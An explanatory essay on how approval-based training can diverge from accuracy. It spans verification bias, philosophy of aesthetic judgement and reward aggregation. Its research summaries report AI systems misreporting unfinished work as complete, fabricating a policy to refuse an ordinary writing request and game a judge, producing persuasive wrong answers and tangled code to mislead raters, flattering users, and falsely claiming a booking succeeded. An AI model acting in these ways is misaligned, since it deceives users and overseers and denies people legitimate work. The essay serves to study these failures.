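A doctor who checks an AI system's diagnosis usually works from the same notes the system used. If the notes leave out a symptom, the doctor and the system can agree and both be wrong. It would be stricter to score the diagnosis against the result of a later biopsy, laboratory culture or operation. Such confirmation is slow, and the procedures can harm patients, so doctors order them only when they have a reason.

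This makes the record of confirmed diagnoses systematically incomplete, a problem epidemiologists call verification bias. Suppose a system tells 1,000 patients with headaches that nothing serious is wrong, and 10 of them have a tumour. Doctors find 100 of the cases worrying and order scans, which reveal four of the tumours. The other six patients with tumours are not scanned, so the record contains four errors instead of ten. If training penalises only recorded errors, the other six reassurances earn full reward. These are also the cases in which the reassurance was most convincing.

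A developer could avoid the bias by scanning patients at random, but a random sample of 100 would contain only one of the ten tumours on average. Measuring the error rate reliably would therefore require very many scans, nearly all of healthy people. Doctors would be right to refuse to biopsy patients at random, because a biopsy carries more risk than a scan.

### How approval rises without accuracy

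In all three cases, an easier check lets some wrong outputs through, and training can then increase the number that get through. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and raters approve all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the 55 approved answers, 5 (9%) are wrong.

Now suppose that training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them. Accuracy hasn't changed, but raters approve the 50 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 55% to 80%, and 37.5% of the approved answers are wrong. In general, if a share $p$ of answers is right and raters approve a share $f$ of the wrong ones,

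$$\text{approval} = p + (1-p)f$$

The developer sees only the approval rate on the left-hand side. Approval would also have reached 80% if the raters had remained as good at catching errors as before and accuracy had risen to 78%. The developer can't tell this excellent outcome from the bad one by looking at approval alone.

If approval gives a reward of 1 and raters approve every right answer but only 10% of wrong ones, a right answer gets 0.9 more reward on average than a wrong one, which puts strong pressure on the model to be right. If raters approve 60% of wrong answers, the advantage falls to 0.4. When the model can't solve a problem at all, its answers differ in reward only by whether they convince the rater, so the model can learn only to be more persuasive from that problem.

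### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

The best-known attempt to observe this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used small models that are now several years old. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approval-based training described earlier, to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers already had correct answers to the questions and thorough tests for the programs, so they could compare approval with correctness.

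They used two reward models for the questions. A task-specific one was trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one to predict preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

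Thirty-five raters then judged answers in three minutes each, and ten students judged programs in ten minutes each, with bonuses for correct verdicts. They approved far more wrong outputs after training:

| Reward used in training | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
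| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change as −1.8 points for the general reward model.

Wen and colleagues also examined why the raters made mistakes. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which raters struggled to read. They relied instead on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests but all of the rater's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake. Raters spent slightly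 longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and raters were misled much less, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. In the critics' reruns, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

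The critics then fixed the setting with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training on the imitation of approval then raised the model's accuracy on the task from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the model's passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or fix the other question setting. In the programming setting, the software had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

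The forum post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original team, who say that truncation is common in popular training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, since raters of hard-to-verify work often can't see the evidence that would settle the question. But the model being trained couldn't see it either. A model that can't find the right answer can improve its reward only by being persuasive, so the question-answering results overstate what would happen in ordinary training. The programming results are more reliable, although the reward there came from two easy tests rather than human approval.

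The critics don't doubt that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers evidence of this from a different setup. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language. On political questions, for example, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures measure wording, so they don't show how many more answers were false.

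### Errors collect where reviewers don't look

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval changes which errors remain, as well as how many. Training removes the mistakes that raters notice and penalise, but leaves the ones they miss, because those don't lower the reward.

Suppose that a body of AI-written research contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 74 of the 100. Training then removes 70 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find 11 of the remaining 30, so their detection rate has fallen from 74% to 37%. If they still believe that they catch 74% of errors, they will estimate that they missed about 4, when they actually missed 19.

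The research in this example has improved, since 19 errors now escape review, down from 26 before training. Concentration alone makes the reviewers overconfident but doesn't make the work worse. The work gets worse if training also produces new errors that are harder to spot, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those reviewers know from human work, and may produce so much research that people check it hastily.

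Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes similar behavior in his daily use of AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that a program can't easily check, the models often stopped early, skipped the difficult parts and presented the work as finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment, it often left out substantial parts without saying so in its report. If he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered that it hadn't.

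AI reviewers only partly solved the problem. Greenblatt found that their ratings could reflect real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for that kind of cheating. He suspects the main cause of the cheating is how developers grade hard-to-check work in training, where leaving out a difficult part may score better than visibly failing at it.

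These are one researcher's observations, and he acknowledges that he pushes the models unusually hard and that some failures may reflect limited ability. He had no access to the training rewards, so his explanation is a guess, though it fits the mechanism well. He sees about a 70% chance that these particular problems will shrink greatly within a year, but he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work.

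### When later use reveals the errors

Many errors are eventually discovered, when a program crashes, a treatment fails or mathematicians building on a theorem reach a contradiction. Developers can then correct the reward, so a temporary gap between approval and accuracy may do little lasting harm. This is true of much ordinary software, where failures appear within days and are easy to trace. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has often corrected its mistakes this way, especially in fields such as physics where researchers can readily test hypotheses, but they think it works less well in psychology.

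Later use can correct a reward, though, only if the error has a noticeable effect and somebody traces that effect back to the output. Either can fail. A broken proof of a true theorem will never lead to a counterexample, because the theorem has none. A patient the system misdiagnosed may recover anyway, or see another doctor whose findings never reach the developer. The leaked test questions in the research script inflate a result that others may cite for years, and a team that fails to reproduce it may blame its own setup.

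Discovering an error also doesn't change a model that has learned to make it, unless the discovery affects later training. If developers correct only the errors that surface in use, the concentration problem recurs over a longer period, because the errors that cause no visible trouble remain.

Sometimes people discover the error, but too late. For example, the only direct test of a safety method may be to deploy the system it is meant to make safe. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about this case, in which AI systems help judge whether the next, more capable system is safe, and reviewers approve a mistaken assessment.

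## When judgement itself sets the standard

The developer has to decide whose reading of a poem counts, because later events can't show that a poem is bad as they can with a program. A student who skims the poem and a critic who rereads it over a month may reach opposite verdicts. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of who is a suitable judge, and these imply different rewards.

### Present liking

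The simplest account is that everyone is the judge of what they like. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume describes this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* before arguing against it. On this view, a feeling of pleasure can't be false because, unlike a belief, it isn't about anything beyond itself. A thousand people could therefore respond to the same poem in a thousand ways and all be right. A reward based on this view would be the user's own immediate rating, without correction.

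Hume thinks people abandon this view once two works are far enough apart in quality. If someone ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton, most readers would find it as absurd as the claim that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

The view that all liking is equally right also gives a developer no basis for choosing when to ask for a rating. Hume observes that a first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought" that obscures how the parts of a work fit together, and that some showy writing pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A reader may give such a story five stars tonight and two next week, and on this view neither rating is more correct than the other.

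### Qualified critics

Hume's standard is the joint verdict of critics with five qualities. They have the good sense to follow how a work's parts serve its purpose, and the delicacy to notice small details. They have practised judging the art and have compared many works. They are free of prejudice, which includes being able to take the position of the author's intended audience.

He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

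The reward that fits Hume's account is the pooled verdict of an expert panel. Hume points out that whether a person has the five qualities of a good judge is a question of fact, so a developer can check some of them, for instance by planting a contradiction between two scenes of a story and dropping raters who miss it. Passing this test shows that a rater reads carefully, but it doesn't confirm any of their verdicts, just as the key in Hume's wine story proved that the men had tasted leather and iron but not that the wine was good.

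Hume thinks everyone else should care what critics like because the principles of taste are nearly the same in all people, so critics feel what others would feel if they noticed as much. He adds that many people who miss a fine passage can enjoy it once someone points it out. A developer could test for this by showing ordinary readers the panel's reasons and asking them to rate the work again. If their ratings don't change, the panel is probably applying a different audience's standard. A shift toward the panel's ratings would be weaker evidence in its favour, because readers may be deferring to experts.

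Even good critics sometimes differ, and Hume accepts that some of these differences are nobody's fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume says no standard can settle such preferences. If a developer averages a panel's preferences into a reward anyway, replacing a few older members with younger ones would change the reward even though nobody had judged better or worse.

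### Better-informed judges

Ideal-observer theories replace actual critics with an imagined one. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an observer who knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly. Kawall stresses that, on such theories, actions are right because the observer would approve of them, so the observer does more than reliably detect which actions are right. Philosophers have given similar accounts of beauty.

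Full-information accounts apply the idea to what is good for one person. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for a person is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully informed and fully rational. Developers can't collect ratings from such a person, so the nearest reward they can use is considered judgement, the verdict a real person reaches after getting the relevant information and taking time to reflect.

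The philosopher David Enoch asks why a person's desires should need this correction. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would be just as right when the battery was dying. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, it seems odd to improve the desires before consulting them.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information corrects a person's picture of the options. His example is a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, and that marriage isn't available. He compares the correction to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can clean the person's palate between flavours and vary the order without any view about which flavour the person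 should prefer.

The ice-cream test is a good model for collecting ratings. A developer can show a rater what a piece of advice would commit them to without deciding in advance which choice is best. Talking raters into a verdict would be manipulation, and Sobel's reply doesn't justify it.

Full information may be impossible, though. In a 1994 paper, Sobel asked how anyone could know what each of their possible first kisses would be like. After trying one, a person can no longer experience another as a first kiss. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, discusses an alternative in which the judge forgets each possible life before sampling the next. But then the judge's verdicts at different times might conflict, and something else would have to decide between them. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the judge must never err. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general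 worry of Sobel's, that the limits full information removes help shape how people value things.

Rosati (1995) objects that people may not care what their fully informed selves want. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example that someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it. Rosati also doubts that one judge could fully appreciate very different lives, such as a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obliviousness. Fully appreciating either life seems to require already being a certain sort of person, and a judge who could become both sorts might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

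Norlin points out that these objections target a judge who knows everything about the options. An account that required only what the person is capable of knowing could avoid them. Rosati herself describes more ordinary good conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Developers could never offer raters more than this, so the objections are a bigger problem for the theory than for its use in practice.

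Her point about chocolate still matters when a developer trains a model to predict what a better-informed user would want. Even an accurate prediction may describe something that doesn't appeal to the actual user. Sobel, defending Railton, says that what is good for a person must engage the concerns they actually have once they understand the options better. This suggests a safeguard in which the developer gives real users the information and sees whether it changes their minds, instead of relying on a prediction alone.

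### When suitable judges disagree

Suppose Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the painters' work well and have thought about it carefully. Kölbel uses this example in *Faultless Disagreement* to define the term. Two people disagree faultlessly if one believes something, the other believes it is not so, and neither has made a mistake.

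Most people think two people can disagree about a matter of taste without either being mistaken, but a short argument seems to rule this out. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. If it is always a mistake to believe something untrue, one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can ever find out which.

One response is that Olivia and Felicity aren't really disagreeing, because Olivia means that she prefers Matisse and Felicity means that she prefers Picasso, and both statements can be true. Kölbel defends a different form of relativism, which keeps the disagreement and rejects a premise of the argument. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) instead locates the conflict in their preferences. A developer doesn't have to choose between these theories, because Olivia and Felicity can both be faultless under all of them.

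Differences in people's judgements are a reason to give them separate rewards. A reward model can take information about the user as an input alongside the answer, so that an essay praising Matisse may score well for Olivia and less well for Felicity. With a single shared reward, training would average out their disagreement as if one of them were wrong.

In some disagreements about taste, someone is at fault. In another of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, but he might think so only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Seeing a photograph of her could change his mind. If a developer built Bob a personal reward from that verdict, the reward would encode his lapse of memory as a preference.

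### Realism about beauty and value

Realists accept the argument against faultless disagreement and conclude that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes a view on which facts make moral judgements true or false. Realism about beauty makes the same claim about aesthetic judgements. If it is correct, no task is purely evaluative. Writing a beautiful poem would then be a hard-to-verify task, because a panel of perfect critics could all agree and still be wrong.

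Kölbel finds the plain version of this view unattractive because it ignores a distinction that people routinely make. Two people who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that someone has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist can say that neither person has reasoned badly, although one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel replies that it is puzzling how someone with all the relevant evidence and faultless reasoning could end up with a false belief. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste.

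For a realist, the reward should be the best available estimate of the fact, which in practice means pooling independent verdicts from many competent judges. Hume's account also leads to a panel, so the two views may produce identical training data. But a unanimous verdict settles the matter for Hume, at least if the critics are as good as he requires, while a realist would keep looking for an error that all the critics shared. The realist has no obvious way to find one, because there is no set of poems whose beauty is already certain to check the critics against.

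Realism, the view that some judgements are correct regardless of what anyone thinks, is hard to believe about whether sardines taste good but much more plausible about whether cruelty is wrong. A developer who treats every moral disagreement as a difference in taste has taken a side in an unsettled philosophical dispute.

### Taste, advice and value trade-offs

Developers often collect ratings of stories, personal advice and moral dilemmas in the same way. In matters of taste, people can usually differ without harming each other. If one reader likes spare prose and another likes ornate prose, a model can write differently for each.

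Advice concerns one person's aims and how their life goes afterwards, so it can be wrong in ways that a story can't. An adviser who approved of the marriage in Sobel's example might have received an excellent rating at the time. Asking the person to rate the advice again five years later would usually give a more accurate reward, because by then they know what the marriage was like.

A later rating isn't always better, however, because following advice can change the person giving the rating. Rosati's contrast between sympathetic and oblivious lives shows how. Suppose a model advises a man to stop worrying about whether his bluntness hurts his friends. He follows the advice, gradually stops noticing their discomfort, and reports five years later that he is very satisfied. His earlier self might have been appalled. The developer can check whether the friends drifted away, but that doesn't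 settle which self should judge the result. If the man endorses the advice both before and after following it, that is much stronger evidence than either rating alone.

Value trade-offs are different again when a single decision binds people who disagree. A hospital might use an AI system to order the queue for intensive-care beds. Some people want the sickest patients to go first, and others want priority for those most likely to recover. The hospital can't give each group its own queue, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another. More information may not end the disagreement, because both groups could know each patient's chances exactly and still rank the patients differently.

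The developer then has to consider the procedure as well as the quality of the answer. Even a wise ranking may be unfair to impose if the patients and staff it binds had no say in it, though giving them a fair vote may produce a poor ranking. Paid raters who happen to be available are a doubtful substitute for the people affected, however carefully they judge. The hospital would also need to decide how much protection a minority should have and how someone could challenge the rule, neither of which can be settled by a higher average rating.

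Hume doesn't extend his tolerance of different tastes to morals. He asks readers to overlook unfamiliar customs in an old poem, but says a poem that describes vice without blaming it has a real defect. People who disagree about values similarly tend to think the other side is wrong, so a procedure has to be one they can accept without changing their minds.

### What pooling does to a divided audience

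Suppose 60% of people want answer A, 40% want answer B, and a bland answer C is everyone's second choice. A wins by majority choice, since 60% prefer it to both B and C.

To find the average ranks, give each first place a 1, each second place a 2 and each third place a 3:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8
- B: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2
- C: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0

The lowest average rank is best, so A wins this way too. If a share $m$ of people prefer A and the rest rank it third, its average rank is $m + 3(1-m) = 3 - 2m$, which is below C's average of 2 whenever $m$ is more than half. Any majority for A is therefore enough to beat C, even though C is everyone's second choice.

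It can become enough if the developer adds another answer, D, which is a clumsier version of B. The larger group ranks D last. The smaller group ranks D below B and C but above A.

| Answer | Rank among the 60% | Rank among the 40% | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 4th | 2.2 |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2.2 |
| C | 2nd | 2nd | 2.0 |
| D | 4th | 3rd | 3.6 |

C now has the best average rank, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and 60% of people still prefer A to each alternative. D has no chance of winning, but adding it pushes A down to fourth place among the minority.

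Something very similar happens inside ordinary reward models. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives as input. The rater's identity is one example. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. For answer $a$, it is

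$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. An answer's comparison with itself counts as a half. In the example with four answers, A scores 0.575 and C scores 0.625. The reward model would therefore give its highest score to C, and training would push the model towards an answer that is nobody's favourite.

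The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can fit any set of scores. Real training data don't meet these conditions exactly, but the example still shows why it matters which answers a developer includes. Most people like A best, but if the sample contains weak variations on B, C can overtake A because everyone prefers C to those variations and only 60% prefer A to them.

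The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. With the three original answers, A wins when everyone reports honestly. If the 40% who want B pretend to prefer C, C's average rank improves to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, which beats A. These raters don't get their favourite, but they avoid the answer they like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is well known in voting theory and carries over to reward models.

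Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families and would mostly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant loses 80% of users 1 point of benefit each and gains the other 20% 20 points each. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, a gain of 3.2 points per user. But the comparisons show only that 80% prefer the answer without the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

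Better analysis of the same comparisons can't fully fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons with hidden context don't always contain enough information to recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Asking people how strongly they feel would add some of the missing information, but it would also give more power to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

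The researchers propose distributional preference learning, which keeps some of the disagreement visible by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which instruction applied. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on helpfulness data alone and 77% on harmlessness data alone. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two, a sign that a hidden factor was dividing the raters.

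The researchers then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, so an answer did well only if it would score acceptably under almost any of the hidden criteria. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of the prompts. With another version of the new method, that figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

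Scoring by the low end makes sense when a low score signals harm. For stories, it would favour C even in the original three-way case, because C is the only answer that nobody ranks last. The method also estimates how divided people are over an answer without recording who is on each side, so it can't give A to the people who want A and B to the rest. To do that, a developer has to record which rater made each choice, or at least something about the rater that predicts the choice.

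For a story, keeping those records would let everyone have their first choice, and settling on C would be a waste. The hospital has only one queue for its beds, so it can't give everyone their first choice. A rule that everybody ranks second may be a reasonable compromise there, provided the people it binds had a fair part in choosing it.

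## Can approval be exploited when approval defines success?

Once a developer has decided whose judgement counts, training pushes the model to win those people's approval by whatever means work. This is clearly a risk with a proof or a diagnosis, because people can approve of a wrong answer. The risk is harder to see with a joke, because a comedian who learns what an audience laughs at and writes more of it hasn't cheated anybody.

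A short argument concludes that nobody can hack approval in a task like this:

1. Reward hacking means raising a measure without raising what it was meant to measure.
2. In an evaluative task, the reward was meant to measure approval.
3. So anything that raises approval raises the real target, and there is nothing left to hack.

*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a judge's approval defines success. An AI agent had to work out what kind of poetry a hidden judge would score highly, using only the judge's scores. The judge was a language model with a rubric of stylistic features. The agent wrote instructions, another model followed them to write poems, and the judge scored the poems. In one run with a judge modelled on Milton, the agent first requested the work of a skilled poet, and the poems averaged 3.3. It then tried other styles and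 tested single features to see which changed the score. Poems written from its final instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics. This closed 91% of the gap in scores between instructions written with no guidance and instructions written by a model that could see the rubric.

Nobody would call this hacking, because the researchers had defined success as a high score from that judge. But if someone wants a Miltonic poem for a friend's funeral, the judge's score only estimates what the mourners will think, and an agent could find features that please the judge but don't move the mourners.

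The second premise is therefore true only if the developer measures the same approval that defines success. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting evaluators' quirks to look preferable without improving their answers. In an evaluative task, "improving" an answer has to mean winning approval from people who are better placed to judge it, or from the same evaluators when they are better placed.

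### Predicted approval and a person's verdict

Training can raise a reward model's score for an answer without changing how a person would judge it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this gap by using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the person. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, trained smaller models to predict those scores, then used them as judges in reinforcement learning.

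Some predictors gave a score without reasoning first. Most of the models trained against them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own predictor, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger predictors delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The largest had looked accurate on ordinary answers, where its agreement with gpt-oss-120b was about 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

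Other predictors learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before giving a score. Models trained against these predictors also earned steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the scores were misleading. One model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse. When a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to succeed, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 answers they inspected.

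The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat the baseline system about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to catch the pattern, but it still gave the refusals high scores.

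If "approval" meant these judges' scores, the refusals would count as excellent creative writing. The experiment didn't collect human verdicts, so it didn't measure how much lower people would rate the answers, but a reader who asks for a story and receives a policy notice would be unlikely to approve. With a stronger judge, the model needed a more elaborate trick, but the gap between predicted and real approval remained.

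### Paid raters and the people the answer is for

Developers can avoid relying on predictions by asking people more often, but these are usually paid raters reading a stranger's question. If a user asks whether to apologise to their sister, the rater has never met her and won't be affected by the outcome. The rater's approval can therefore be poor evidence of what the user would think on reflection.

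*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between imagined and real conflicts. It reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on the effects of flattering advice about personal conflicts. In two, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read one reply, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Endorsement raised people's belief that they were in the right in all three experiments. The difference was about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined dilemmas, and 1.0 for people's own conflicts.

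People playing the part of a user evidently didn't respond quite as users did. But the experiments differed in other ways. One used an eight-turn chat and the other a single reply, and the researchers had chosen the imaginary dilemmas because a crowd had already found the person at fault. The comparison is therefore only a reason for caution about raters who stand in for users.

Collecting ratings from users themselves removes the need for other raters to stand in for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this is also commercially attractive, because users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. But users may give these ratings too early, or for reasons they themselves would reject.

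### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal,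 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither explanation gives the reward weights or any measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy.

OpenAI had mixed evidence before the launch. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the expert testers had specifically flagged sycophancy, but some had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

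A defender of the short argument could reply that the users were right. ChatGPT exists for them, they liked the new version, and a few employees with different tastes shouldn't overrule them. OpenAI's accounts don't fully refute this, because they don't cover whether the users who liked the update in testing later stopped liking it. But a thumbs-up is a user's judgement of one reply, and it doesn't show whether they want an assistant that praises every plan they bring to it. The expert testers had at least spent a long time with the model before they gave an opinion.

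### Fiction that impresses and then palls

Fiction is a simpler case because it doesn't involve bad advice. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an analysis by another blogger, Nostalgebraist, of stories the model R1 wrote in early 2025. Nostalgebraist said the stories were full of "eyeball kicks", a phrase borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy touches that dazzle a reader at once. Alexander quotes several examples, some from an experimental OpenAI fiction model. In one, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards. In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and coils up beneath the kitchen table.

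Alexander describes two ways such writing disappoints. Some lines sound literary for half a second, until the reader notices that they don't mean anything. Others make sense and become irritating only because there is one every three sentences. Nostalgebraist and a writer called Coagulopath catalogued the habits, including 20 or 30 recurring images such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats. After about ten stories, a reader can recognise the style at a glance.

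A slower reading would catch the meaningless lines but not the repetition, because a rater who sees only one story can't tell that the model's next nine contain the same shadow. Each story might deserve its high rating, yet the ten could still be tiresome to read together. To measure that, a developer has to ask raters to judge ten stories by the same model as a set.

The evidence is the reaction of a few attentive readers, and no experiment followed ratings over time. Alexander only supposes that the models learned these habits from the ratings of people with little training. He also mentions that his toddlers adore sparkles, smiling animals and a song called "Choo Choo Train". A song that still delights a child at the fiftieth hearing has succeeded with its audience, however crude its methods. Showy prose fails because the adults it was written for stop liking it, not because it uses such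 methods.

### Approval that rests on a false belief

The Decoder reports one of the exchanges Cheng and colleagues collected. Someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that there were no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

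In the experiments, people rated endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for advice. A reward based on either measure would favour flattery. Endorsing replies also made people less willing to repair the relationship, by about 10% among those discussing a real conflict. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

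Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. They seem to have valued its support partly because they thought it was impartial. In fact, the chatbot would have sided with them whatever they had done. People can reasonably want comfort and know that they are getting it, but these participants' approval was based partly on a mistaken belief about what they were getting.

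Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral adviser. Every participant's chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour, so the results don't show how much the flattery raised people's opinion of themselves and how much the criticism lowered it. Nor did anyone establish who had been at fault in the real conflicts. But if the two groups' conflicts were alike on average, as one would expect with 800 people, the chatbots caused the difference in their verdicts. That means an adviser's fixed policy changed how at least one group judged its own behaviour.

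The flattering chatbots in that study didn't learn from the participants' ratings, but Williams and colleagues had earlier trained a model directly on user approval, with another language model playing most of the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now several years old, and repeatedly trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In one setting, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to get a thumbs-up without providing a ticket, either by claiming that the booking had gone through or by asking about the weather in New York to put the user off the trip.

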